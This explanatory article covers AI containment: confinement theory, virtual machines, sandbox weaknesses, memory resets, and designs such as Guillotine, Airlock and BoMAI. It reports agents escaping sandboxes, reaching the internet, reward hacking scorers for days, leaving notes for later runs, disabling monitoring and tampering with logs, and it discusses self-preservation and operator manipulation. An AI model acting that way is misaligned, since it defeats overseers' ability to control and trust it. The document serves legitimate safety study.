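# Containing an AI with virtual machines, memory wiping and restricted input and output

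## What does it mean to contain an AI?

Containment, also known as boxing or confinement, means running an artificial intelligence in an environment where it can exchange only authorised information with the outside. The operators might allow a text terminal and a connection to one database, or only a yes or no answer, and they try to close every other channel. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long run untrusted code in restricted environments called sandboxes. AI researchers adopted these tools, along with a problem that the engineers already knew was hard.

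### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The program has to return results to the customer and send a copy of the bill to its owner. The confinement problem is how to make sure that the program does not also pass the customer's data to its owner. Ordinary access controls do not solve this, because the program has to be able to read the data. Lampson also noticed that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong answers.

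Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it could not leak data, even if confinement stopped it from working. He first required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could store a customer's data and hand it over when its owner next called it. For a memoryless program, a rule of total isolation is enough: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson immediately dismissed this rule as impractical. A program can do very little without asking the operating system for files or processor time, and even those requests can leak data.

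So he relaxed the rule to let a confined program call any program that is either trusted or also confined, which he called transitivity. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the operating system blocks every route by which data could get out.

Lampson sorted those routes into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the confined program can write something an outsider reads later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill, whose amount could carry a hidden message. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs can observe. For the legitimate and covert channels he added two more rules. Masking means the customer determines everything the program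 puts into them. The customer works out the bill, for example, and the owner can accept or refuse it. Enforcement means the operating system holds the program to what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down.

All this is conceptually simple but can be very demanding in practice. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already offered a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

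*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that such a ceiling limits the damage only if the sender doesn't pick out the most harmful information to leak. Lampson could take this for granted, because an ordinary program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score rather than any other part of the record. But a system that can reason, and that shares enough background knowledge with the receiver, could use its last available bit to convey the most damaging fact. The ceiling still limits the damage when the harm is spread thinly over a large record.

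### From leaky programs to AI

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the problem to AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed whether people could study a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, inside a "leakproof" simulated world. Yampolskiy tried to make that question precise by defining the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment where no information passes in or out, through legitimate or covert channels, without the permission of whoever runs the confinement.

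Yampolskiy's definition stays close to Lampson's wording, but the situation is different. Lampson's program served a dishonest owner, whereas an AI may itself be the adversary. Information flowing in is now a danger too, because the AI could use what it learns. Lampson also deliberately left out programs that do not perform as advertised, for which he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. With AI, such programs are a large part of the worry, because one could respect every limit in Yampolskiy's definition and still do harm through an authorised answer, by giving bad advice or by talking its reader into something.

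The word "permission" also matters, because operators who permit no output get no use from the AI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines containment strictly, so that neither a contained machine's output nor the way it computes that output may leak classified information. If everything about the real world is classified, such a machine cannot help with any real problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers's judgment that a truly leakproof simulated world is "impossible, or at least pointless". In practice, then, containment is always partial, and people argue about which openings to leave and how wide to make them. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy wrote that secure long-term confinement is unlikely but that his proposals might give researchers a little more time.

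### Four measures

A virtual machine is a computer made of software. A program called the hypervisor creates it on a real computer, the host, and controls its access to the hardware. The software inside, the guest, runs as though it had a whole machine to itself. Running an AI in one is meant to prevent direct interference. Without a barrier of this kind, code that an AI writes and runs could read the operators' files, switch off their monitoring or reach other computers on the network.

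A memory reset returns the AI and its environment to a fixed earlier state between runs. This is Lampson's memorylessness, but his concern was stored customer data. Operators of an AI are more concerned that it could carry over what it has learned about its researchers and restrictions, or any unfinished attempt to get past those restrictions.

Restricting input and output limits what the system can receive and send. The standard example is an oracle, an AI that may only answer questions. Operators restrict output to stop commands that act on outside equipment and messages that manipulate their readers. They restrict input to withhold material that would help a system plan against them. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), such material includes personal information about the researchers, books on psychology or negotiation,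 and manuals for the AI's hardware.

A simulated world is an artificial environment, such as a game, in which the AI does all its perceiving and acting, so its actions can't damage anything real. If the designers leave few enough clues about the outside world, the AI should also learn too little to make plans about it. Babcock and colleagues remark that an AI DeepMind built to play Atari games was arguably already in this position.

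### What is in the box today

Language models usually run outside the sandbox, though much of the older writing pictures the whole AI inside it. A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that make up the model, sit on separate, dedicated servers. These servers take in the model's context, which is the text available to it during one run, and produce more text. If that text contains a command, an ordinary program runs it in the sandbox and copies the result back into the context, and the cycle repeats. A model that works through a task in this way is an agent, and the sandbox encloses the agent's tools and the code it runs.

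OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an arrangement of this type. Each run had its own software container, which is a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine because programs in it share the host's operating system. Inside the container, the agent had a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages, although the exact set varied with the task. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, and others had limited access.

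An AI can "escape" in two ways. Its actions escape when its commands reach machines that the operators meant to put out of bounds, even if its weights stay where they are. The operators can still halt the agent by stopping the servers that run the model, though they cannot undo what it has already done. Its weights escape when a human thief or the AI itself makes a copy outside the operators' control. Whoever holds that copy can run the model on other hardware without the original restrictions, and the operators can no longer halt it by stopping their own servers.

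Sandboxing an agent and protecting its weights therefore require different defences. An intruder can break into the servers that store the weights even if the sandbox is secure, and a command can leave through a gap in the sandbox even if the servers are secure. Lampson's transitivity rule is especially relevant to the sandbox, because containment depends on every service the agent may call. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

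### Why a system would leave

The older explanation is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power and money, and impossible to reach after a shutdown. An advanced AI might therefore try to gain resources and protect itself whatever goal its designers gave it. Babcock and colleagues base their threat model on this thesis, known as "basic AI drives". They expect that an unsafe system would have reason to falsify tests, acquire resources and copy itself onto other computers. They write that even if the thesis is false, it can still serve as a sort of upper bound on how hard the problem is.

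An AI may also try to break out simply because the sandbox blocks something it needs to finish its task. OpenAI reports that the breakout of July 2026 was a by-product of its models' attempts to solve test problems. An AI may also pursue a high score instead of a solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the same events by the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigators found that agents spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

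That is firmer evidence than an argument about what any advanced AI would want, but it comes from one company's tests, in which OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The two motives also overlap. An agent that collects passwords to finish an exercise is acquiring resources, as the general thesis predicts, and an observer who sees only the behaviour may not be able to tell how far it would go. The difference still matters in practice. An agent that leaves because it cannot complete its task might stay if it had an acceptable way to give up, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of what went wrong. A way to give up would not give a system that wanted resources for their general usefulness a reason to stay.

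### The testing dilemma

Nobody knows a new system's motives or capabilities until someone tests it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes the dilemma this creates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs about as well as humans at most intellectual tasks. A careful team would test such a system thoroughly before using it, but testing means running it, and running a system of human-level intelligence or above may already be dangerous. A preliminary test to find out whether the main tests are safe would have the same problem, because it would also involve running the system.

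In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues propose building a container in which researchers can safely test even a dangerous AI. The container has to stop the AI from escaping and from tampering with the tests, so unplugging the network cable is not enough. They agree with critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it during development to help build systems that would not need it, such as ones that reliably accept correction from their developers.

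A milder form of the dilemma arises again when a team decides how strong the container should be. The right strength depends on what the system can do, but the team has to choose before it has learned this from the tests. The three authors distinguish three grades of container, largely by how much each burdens the developers.

Light containment, such as an ordinary virtual machine, is simple and convenient enough for researchers who do not expect to produce anything dangerous. The authors doubt that it would hold a superintelligent system. They think it is mainly useful to groups that have not yet built an AGI and need to be sure that one would not get out before they noticed they had built it.

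Medium containment raises costs modestly, keeping them within the same order of magnitude as without it. It includes preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. The authors think responsible teams that know they may be dealing with human-level AI would probably accept this level of containment.

Heavy containment is the grade for a system that might find any flaw that exists. It requires a strong theoretical reason to believe that the AI cannot get around the barrier, even if this makes the AI much slower and less useful. For example, the AI may be allowed to answer only a small number of yes-or-no questions.

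The same measure can count as different grades of containment depending on how far the designers take it. A simulated world is medium containment when it supplies only what the AI perceives and acts on. It would be heavy containment if all of the AI's computation took place inside the simulation and someone could prove that a full description of the simulated world revealed nothing significant about the outside world. Such a proof may not be achievable.

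## How does a virtual machine isolate a program, and where can isolation fail?

An ordinary virtual machine counts as light containment because it adds little overhead. Most of what a guest program does, such as adding two numbers, needs no supervision, so the host's processor does it at full speed. The hypervisor takes over only when the guest attempts something that could affect the host or another guest. The isolation holds if the processor catches every such attempt and the hypervisor handles each one correctly.

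### Popek and Goldberg's conditions

In *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* (1974), Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out when a computer can support this arrangement. They set three conditions for a virtual machine monitor, now usually called a hypervisor. Programs must behave under it essentially as they would on the bare machine. Harmless instructions must run directly on the processor. The monitor must control all of the machine's resources, so that a guest can use only what the monitor has given it.

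Whether a monitor can meet these conditions depends on the processor. Processors have a supervisor mode for the operating system and a restricted user mode for other programs. An instruction is privileged if it works in supervisor mode but traps in user mode, which means that the processor stops the program and hands control to the supervisor. An instruction is sensitive if it can change the machine's mode or its allocation of resources, or if its result depends on them. Popek and Goldberg proved that a monitor is possible on a conventional machine whenever

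sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions,

that is, whenever every sensitive instruction is also privileged. The monitor can then run the entire guest, operating system included, in user mode. Each sensitive instruction traps. The monitor works out what the instruction would have done on the guest's imaginary machine, updates its record of that machine and lets the guest continue. Engineers call this trap-and-emulate.

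The x86 processors in most personal computers originally failed the test because some sensitive instructions ran in user mode without trapping. Intel and AMD solved this in the mid-2000s by adding a mode for hypervisors.

Popek and Goldberg allow a guest to have less memory than the real machine and to differ from it in timing. Most users can ignore the timing difference, but it matters for containment because a program that measures time can learn something about whatever else is using the processor.

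### From a request to the hardware

When a program in the guest needs more memory, it asks the guest's operating system. The operating system picks a free block of what it treats as physical memory and records the block in a table, which translates the program's addresses into addresses in that memory. On a modern processor, the hypervisor is not involved in these steps.

However, the guest's "physical" addresses aren't real either, and the hypervisor keeps a second table that translates them into locations in the host's memory. The processor applies both tables whenever the program reads or writes. If the second table has an entry for the address, the access goes ahead at hardware speed. If not, the processor suspends the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor, which can supply real memory or refuse. The guest cannot edit the second table, so it cannot even specify the address of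 memory that isn't its own.

Disk and network requests take a longer route. Many virtual machines use an open standard called Virtio, whose workings Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues summarise in *Airlock* (2026), a design for confining AI agents. Virtio splits each device into a driver inside the guest and a backend, which usually runs on the host. Sending a packet of data over the network takes four steps:

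1. The driver writes the packet into a buffer, in memory that both sides can use.
2. It adds the buffer's address and length to a shared queue and signals the backend.
3. The backend finds the buffer, passes the packet to the network and signals that it has finished.
4. The driver frees the buffer or uses it again.

For incoming data, the driver puts empty buffers in the queue beforehand and the backend fills them. Disk requests work similarly, with the backend often reading from a large file on the host that serves as the guest's disk. Operators can enforce rules at the backend, such as refusing connections to forbidden addresses. They can also remove a guest's network access entirely by not giving it a network device.

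The backend is also the weak part of the design, because it is ordinary software that handles data written by the guest, whereas the processor itself enforces the memory tables. If a backend mishandles a malformed request, the guest may be able to read or overwrite memory on the host's side of the boundary. Security engineers call all the code that an attacker can reach in this way the attack surface, and every device adds to it.

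Virtual devices that imitate real hardware tend to add the most opportunities for isolation to fail. They let an unmodified operating system run in the guest, but the host has to reproduce the behaviour of a particular disk controller or graphics card, including its obsolete features. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), cloud companies typically replace general-purpose emulators with purpose-built programs that offer only a minimal set of devices. A virtual machine stripped down like this is called a microVM.

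### What each kind of isolation trusts

Every form of isolation relies on some part of the computer working as intended. Those in the table all rely on the hardware, but they differ in how much software they also rely on.

| Type | Where the boundary lies | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | In the system that runs programs in one language, such as Java or WebAssembly | That system, and every outside library it calls |
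| Operating-system sandbox | In the kernel, the core of the operating system, which refuses most requests from the program | The parts of the kernel that the program can still reach, and the list of permitted requests |
| Software container | In the kernel, which gives each group of programs its own view of files, processes and network | The shared kernel, and the program that sets up containers |
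| MicroVM | In the processor's memory protection and a few virtual devices | The hypervisor and a small amount of device code |
| Full virtual machine | In the same memory protection and many virtual devices | The hypervisor and a large amount of device code |
| Air gap | In the physical absence of a network connection | The staff, the building and anything they carry in or out |

Language-level sandboxes offer the cleanest isolation in theory, since a program without network functions should be unable to open a connection. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes how they can still fail. Programs in safe languages usually call libraries written in unsafe ones, where common mistakes can corrupt memory. Even without such a library, some computations can physically disturb the memory chips, and researchers have corrupted memory this way from inside a JavaScript interpreter.

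*SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM for coding agents, groups operating-system sandboxes with software containers because both share the host's kernel. A single exploitable bug in that kernel can defeat either of them. One remedy is to put a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which an ordinary program acts as this second kernel and intercepts every request from the agent's container before it reaches the host's. This adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows sequential file reading by roughly 20 to 40 per cent. Users would hardly notice, because the language model takes half a second to three seconds to respond.

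A virtual machine's isolation depends on software as well as hardware. The processor enforces the memory boundary, but a hypervisor fills in the tables the processor uses, and software backends serve the devices. A January 2026 Microsoft post about serverless computing therefore overstates the difference when it argues for virtual machines by saying that kernel flaws can defeat software boundaries, whereas hardware boundaries are "immutable". A better argument for a microVM is that it has much less code to attack than a full operating system kernel.

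Babcock and colleagues also describe instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates every instruction and the guest never runs directly on the processor. Malware analysts use it, but it is slow. Babcock and colleagues advise developers to combine techniques from different categories, since techniques within one category tend to share the same limitations. For example, a container nested inside another still depends on the same kernel.

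### Six requirements for an AI container

A container for testing an AI also has to protect the tests. *The AGI Containment Problem* starts from the idea that developers should be able to treat an AI's operation as a series of calculations whose results depend only on their inputs and which have no side effects. Its six requirements each rule out a way of departing from that model:

- The container should let developers know everything the AI interacts with and block all other channels. These include the internet, but also radio interference, the remains of deleted files and anything stored between tests.
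- The AI should have no direct control over logs or debugging information. A programmer who inspects its state should see the computation that actually took place.
- Checks on the running system should be reliable. They include tripwires, which shut the AI down when something looks wrong. The AI should be unable to remove them or study them in detail.
- A test should be reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same result and any randomness comes from a known starting number.
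- After a test, developers should be able to return the hardware to a pristine state. The AI should therefore never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices.
- Separate tests should be unable to communicate, whether they run at the same time or on the same hardware.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does almost nothing for the other five. An AI on a disconnected computer could still falsify its logs, disable a tripwire or leave something in the firmware for its next run. The gap may also be incomplete, because developers sometimes make unofficial connections to get round a technical problem, and a computation can affect a machine's radio emissions. Shielding against those emissions exists, but few organisations outside the military use it.

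Isolation is also difficult when an AI runs on many machines. Babcock and colleagues expected advanced AI to run on a cluster of machines connected to each other but not to the internet, and none of the sandboxing tools they examined had a suitable design for this. An air gap around the whole cluster would leave traffic between its machines uncontrolled.

In 2016 the authors knew of no software that met all six requirements. A virtual machine partly meets several of them. For example, it can keep its logs on the host, and its operators can discard the guest after each run. It does not guarantee reproducibility. Even in a virtual machine, an agent that reads live web pages can't be rerun exactly, because the pages may have changed.

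Recent incidents support some of these requirements. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that isolation between sandboxes failed at OpenAI, which has since resumed training without live internet access.

### Hypervisor bugs

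In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched the main public database of software flaws for common virtualisation and sandboxing products. For every major product they checked, the database listed a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years. The rate of new discoveries suggested that many more flaws remained.

Published flaws that might let a program escape a microVM are still few, but they now exist. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts two published flaws in Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, and classes both as possible escapes. Both appeared in 2026 and overturned the study's earlier finding that Firecracker had no published escapes. Two of the three microVM systems compared acquired a flaw of this class within about four months. The study also classes as possible escapes 13 of 16 historical flaws in runc, a program that sets up software containers.

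Ranking products by these numbers would be a mistake, because a product may have few known flaws either because its code is good or because few people have looked, and counting rules differ. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (2026) examines a desktop system that keeps its user's activities in separate virtual machines. For example, that system's official record does not list a hypervisor flaw as affecting it if the flaw can only crash the host. The study also describes the system's attack surface as redistributed across the hypervisor, the hardware, the virtual machines that handle devices and a small core of its own code. Moving a risky driver into its own virtual machine limits what an attacker gains by taking it over, but the driver can still be attacked.

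Direct tests are more informative, and in 2026 AI systems became capable enough to carry them out. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how an engineer at the security company told an OpenAI model built for security work to break out of the ordinary virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. He counts three escapes, although the first only crashed the host, and the agent process itself had started outside the virtual machine, with a connection into it. The agent still reached the host's files through flaws in the virtual machine software, including some that the developers had already fixed but that remained in the engineer's version. One flaw was in a networking component he had never heard of. The security writer Schneier wrote "It won't work" when he linked to the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

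In August, the same agent crashed the machine when tested against Firecracker but did not get out. In October, Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* ("From the guest VM straight to root"), reported that the cloud company Vercel had confirmed a complete escape from a virtual machine, and presented this as a reason to revise what the Firecracker test had suggested. In November, The Hacker News reported that researchers inside a guest had read 127 gigabytes of memory from a cloud provider's host. A minimal microVM is still clearly harder to attack than a full virtual machine, but it needs to be updated promptly and backed by a second barrier.

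### Graphics processors and shared chips

AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which most sandboxes can do without. *The AGI Containment Problem* noted in 2016 that GPUs had highly complex firmware and shared memory with the host, but lacked the protections that ordinary processors have. Their drivers have a complicated attack surface and must have low-level access to the hardware. Babcock and colleagues were not sure how to address this, but they suggested checking and limiting the commands that programs can send to the GPU.

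A common arrangement, called passthrough, gives the guest a whole GPU. The GPU can then read and write memory without going through the processor, so separate hardware has to translate and restrict the addresses the GPU uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* treats passthrough as weakening the isolation boundary. Protection has improved since 2016, and some Nvidia GPUs can now shield the model and its data from the host. Many agents avoid the problem because their model runs on separate servers, so the sandbox needs no GPU unless the agent's task is to train or run models.

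Guests can also learn about each other without any bug in the hypervisor. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and it predicts which instructions will come next from what it has run before. Programs that share this hardware affect one another's speed. A guest that times its own work may infer something about what another program is doing. This is called a side channel. If both programs cooperate, the same effect becomes one of Lampson's covert channels.

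Operators can reduce this leakage by clearing the shared parts when the processor switches programs or by giving each guest its own processor cores. Intel says it can mitigate side channels as researchers find them but cannot eliminate them. For AI containment, a side channel that reveals how the sandbox works could be just as serious as one that reveals another guest's password, because it would help the AI look for further weaknesses.

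### Configuration errors

Even a hypervisor with no flaws can't protect a folder of passwords that the operator shares with the guest. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents that run on their users' own machines. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities, and running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that handled incoming material, so an attacker who took over the input code could also reach the access rules.

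The researchers argue that established operating-system methods would mitigate many, but not all, of these weaknesses. The main method is to put the code that enforces a rule where the restricted program cannot reach it. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run them without any sandbox.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for an AI model that may be studying its container in order to escape. The hypervisor would enclose the model's own computation, whereas most current sandboxes enclose only an agent's tools. The design is intended for future systems that could threaten human survival, and it has hardware, software, physical and legal layers.

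The hardware layer is the most unusual. A normal computer runs the guest and hypervisor on the same processor cores, which is how each can see traces of the other. Guillotine has separate model cores and hypervisor cores, each with its own memory, and no wiring connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory. The guest has no instruction that could access the hypervisor, so Guillotine doesn't need the second address table or trap-and-emulate. But a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read or change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches or switch it off. It can also stop the model from creating or altering executable code, to prevent the model from improving itself.

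To use any other device, including a GPU, the model writes a request to a small area of shared memory. A hypervisor core inspects the request and, if it seems reasonable, operates the device itself. The hypervisor doesn't imitate devices or share cores among guests, so its code can be short, and the designers want a mathematical proof that it is correct. The hypervisor records what the model does and sends the record to a program that looks for misbehaviour. On the network, it identifies itself as a Guillotine machine so that other computers can take precautions. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines in case their models try to improve one another.

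The physical layer takes over if everything else fails. Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally under supervision.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more.
3. Severed: the model has no inputs or outputs, but investigators can still examine its memory.
4. Offline: all the cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables.
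5. Decapitation: the machinery damages the cables, so that staff have to replace them.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

Seven administrators share control. Three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, which makes it harder for a model to get out by persuading a few of them. The hypervisor can tighten isolation by itself but cannot relax it. If it loses contact with the administrators' console, the system goes offline. In standard operation, the model can still reach the network through the hypervisor. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as "air-gapped", but that applies only from the fourth level.

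The legal layer would require developers to run dangerous models on such machines. Regulators would inspect the buildings in person and use a cryptographic procedure called attestation to check remotely that a machine has the right hardware and software. Developers who complied would face less liability if something went wrong.

Nobody appears to have built Guillotine. The 2025 workshop paper by Mickens and colleagues describes no prototype and reports no measurements. Apple's devices already lock down executable code in a similar way, and engineers have proved small hypervisors correct, but the divided processor would need new chips. Nobody knows how much slower a model would run if a hypervisor core had to approve every request to the GPU, which does most of the computation. The design also doesn't specify how to recognise misbehaviour, which the decision to raise the isolation level often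 depends on.

Two prototypes from late 2026 implement more modest versions of these ideas. Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, puts an agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, using processor features that protect each from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has only two connections, one for files and one for communication, and the supervisor's machine handles both. Even an agent that took over its entire virtual machine could not change the rules, read the stored passwords or alter the logs.

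The team tested Airlock on a development board that stood in for processors with the necessary features. A set of everyday tasks took 7 per cent longer on average with Airlock. Its guarantees fail if the chip, its firmware or the supervisor's machine has an exploitable flaw. Some timing channels also remain. Unlike Guillotine, Airlock does not contain the model, which in these tests ran on OpenAI's servers.

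The other prototype resembles Guillotine's legal layer. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test systems before selling them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes one built on existing Intel and Nvidia chips. The sandbox checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones and produces signed records that several regulators can verify independently, without seeing the model's weights. Producing these records adds less than 1 per cent to the running time. But KNOX is designed to guard against malicious material the agent reads, not to hold a model that is itself trying to escape.

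## What does wiping memory between runs prevent?

A virtual machine separates an AI from the computer it runs on. Resetting the AI's memory returns it to its starting state between runs, which separates each run from the next.

### The case for resets

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed resetting an oracle after every run. He wrote that this would prevent "certain types of long term plans", and classed it as a limit on what the oracle can know rather than on what it can physically do. Following *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a longer paper he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, he ranked resetting above nesting virtual machines and above restricting the oracle's input.

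Wiping memory between runs prevents plans that depend on the oracle remembering earlier runs. An oracle that wanted to win over an operator might try a different argument each day and remember which ones worked. If its memory is wiped every night, it can't learn from the operator's reactions from previous days. It can still carry out a plan that fits into a single run, or one that other people finish for it, such as when a reader follows its bad advice after the memory wipe.

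Babcock and colleagues wanted to stop an AI from learning about its researchers over many runs. They thought an AI that could run experiments might work out its surroundings, as humanity did. A reset forces it to start those experiments again. They also recommended intrusion detection, which halts the AI when code runs where it shouldn't, partly because this would keep the AI from building on its progress towards breaking out.

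Detection matters because wiping memory does not make escape attempts less frequent. Suppose an AI has a one in a thousand chance of escaping during each run and remembers nothing between runs. The chance that it escapes at least once in a thousand runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Memory would make this worse, since the AI could learn from each failure. But if operators respond to a failed attempt only by wiping the machine, the AI has the same chance of escaping on the next run.

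Wiping memory between runs also doesn't stop an agent from using what it learned on the first day of a long run on the third day. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents kept trying to cheat for days.

### Where information can survive

Armstrong imagined resetting the whole AI. Operators of today's AI agents usually reset only a virtual machine, and information can also remain outside it. They reset the machine by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its disk, memory and processor state. This discards every change made inside the machine since the snapshot was taken.

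| Where information stays | What may remain after a run | Does restoring the snapshot remove it? | What else would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything the model read and wrote | Only if the program that keeps the context runs inside the virtual machine | Starting the next run with a new context |
| Sandbox | Files, installed software, programs still running | Yes | Deleting the virtual machine |
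| Shared services and caches | Downloaded software, database entries, copies kept for speed | No | Resetting each service, or giving every run its own |
| Saved memory | Notes that an agent product keeps for later runs | No, if the product stores them elsewhere | Deleting the notes |
| Weights | The effects of training on earlier runs | No | Going back to older weights |
| People and records | Memories, logs, accepted work, publications | No | Nothing reliable |

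A model's weights change during training, not during an ordinary run. In reinforcement learning, developers train the model on its own scored attempts at tasks. Even if they reset every sandbox between attempts, the model will still get better at whatever earned a high score, including cheating, without needing a record of the attempts.

An AI could also hide information in firmware, which a snapshot does not cover. Researchers publish what they find, so a later model's training data may include descriptions of its predecessors' tests.

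### One run, followed through a reset

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model runs on separate servers, and its tools run in a virtual machine that starts with a copy of the program's code. During the run, the agent finds that it can't open one of the folders and that the monitoring software blocks a certain kind of command. It writes both facts in a notes file. It downloads some software through a service that other agents share, finds the fault and submits a corrected file with a comment explaining the change. The operators then restore the virtual machine from a snapshot taken before the run.

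Wiping the virtual machine deletes the notes file and the agent's copy of the downloaded software. The agent's context was never in the virtual machine, but the operators start the next run with a new context, so the next agent does not know about the folder or the blocked command.

The shared service still has a copy of the software and a record of the request. If later agents can see either, they can learn something about the earlier run. The company has also kept a transcript, and if it trains its next model on that transcript, some trace of what the agent learned about the monitoring may end up in the weights.

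The corrected file can also carry information from one run to the next. An engineer reads the file, approves it and adds it to the program. The next virtual machine starts with the latest version of the program, so the agent's comment in the file reaches a clean sandbox. Lampson would have called the file a legitimate channel. The company can give each run its own download service and keep transcripts out of training, but it can't throw away the corrected file, because it runs the agent to produce that file.

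### The same motives return

The restored system has the same weights, and if it gets the same task and instructions, it also has the same reasons to act. An agent that tried to get round a blocked command because it couldn't finish its task otherwise will probably try again. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns that most oracles will have a motive to gain more control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. An oracle with that motive would still have it after each reset.

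A system may even have a motive to help its successors. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that an AI that knows it exists and has goals would probably want similar AIs to continue to exist, because they might achieve the same goals. It would then have a reason to leave something useful where the reset won't erase it. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026 by leaving notes for later runs, though possibly for a different reason.

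A system may not even need notes to follow the same plan across runs. Armstrong suggested asking several oracles the same question without letting them communicate, since a lie would succeed only if they all told the same one. He wanted the oracles to be quite different, preferably with different motives. But successive runs of a reset system are about as similar as two oracles can be. If one run can work out a plan from scratch, the next probably can too.

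### The boxed myopic agent

Armstrong expected little from further work on restricting an oracle's abilities and more from work on its motives. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019; published at AAAI in 2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter formally proposed a design that addresses motive, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. Cohen and his colleagues worried that a sufficiently capable learner would seize control of the reward instead of earning it, and would disable any people who might interfere.

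BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, m. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. In episode i, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

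r(i,1) + r(i,2) + … + r(i,m),

where r(i,j) is the reward at step j. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

The design needs both the room and this short horizon. Without the room, BoMAI could raise its reward by affecting the outside world during an episode. If it also maximized reward from later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would raise its reward after the operator came back. With both restrictions, BoMAI has already received all the reward it is maximizing by the time its actions can affect anything outside.

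BoMAI, however, keeps the history of every episode and uses it to learn how its world behaves. Armstrong's reset oracle remembers nothing from before a run, though it may care about what happens afterwards.

BoMAI also learns from a second person, a mentor, who chooses its actions for some entire episodes. These episodes are more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and their probability falls towards zero as less remains to be learned. In the online discussion of his early draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen explained why BoMAI does not explore by itself. The exploration methods he had considered would make an agent so curious that it had to try killing everyone, in case that earned a reward.

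Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. A reward is a number in a computer's memory, and somebody could change it after the door opens. BoMAI might come to believe that the stored number counts, not the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the memory. Experience can't rule this belief out, because the stored and typed numbers match as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

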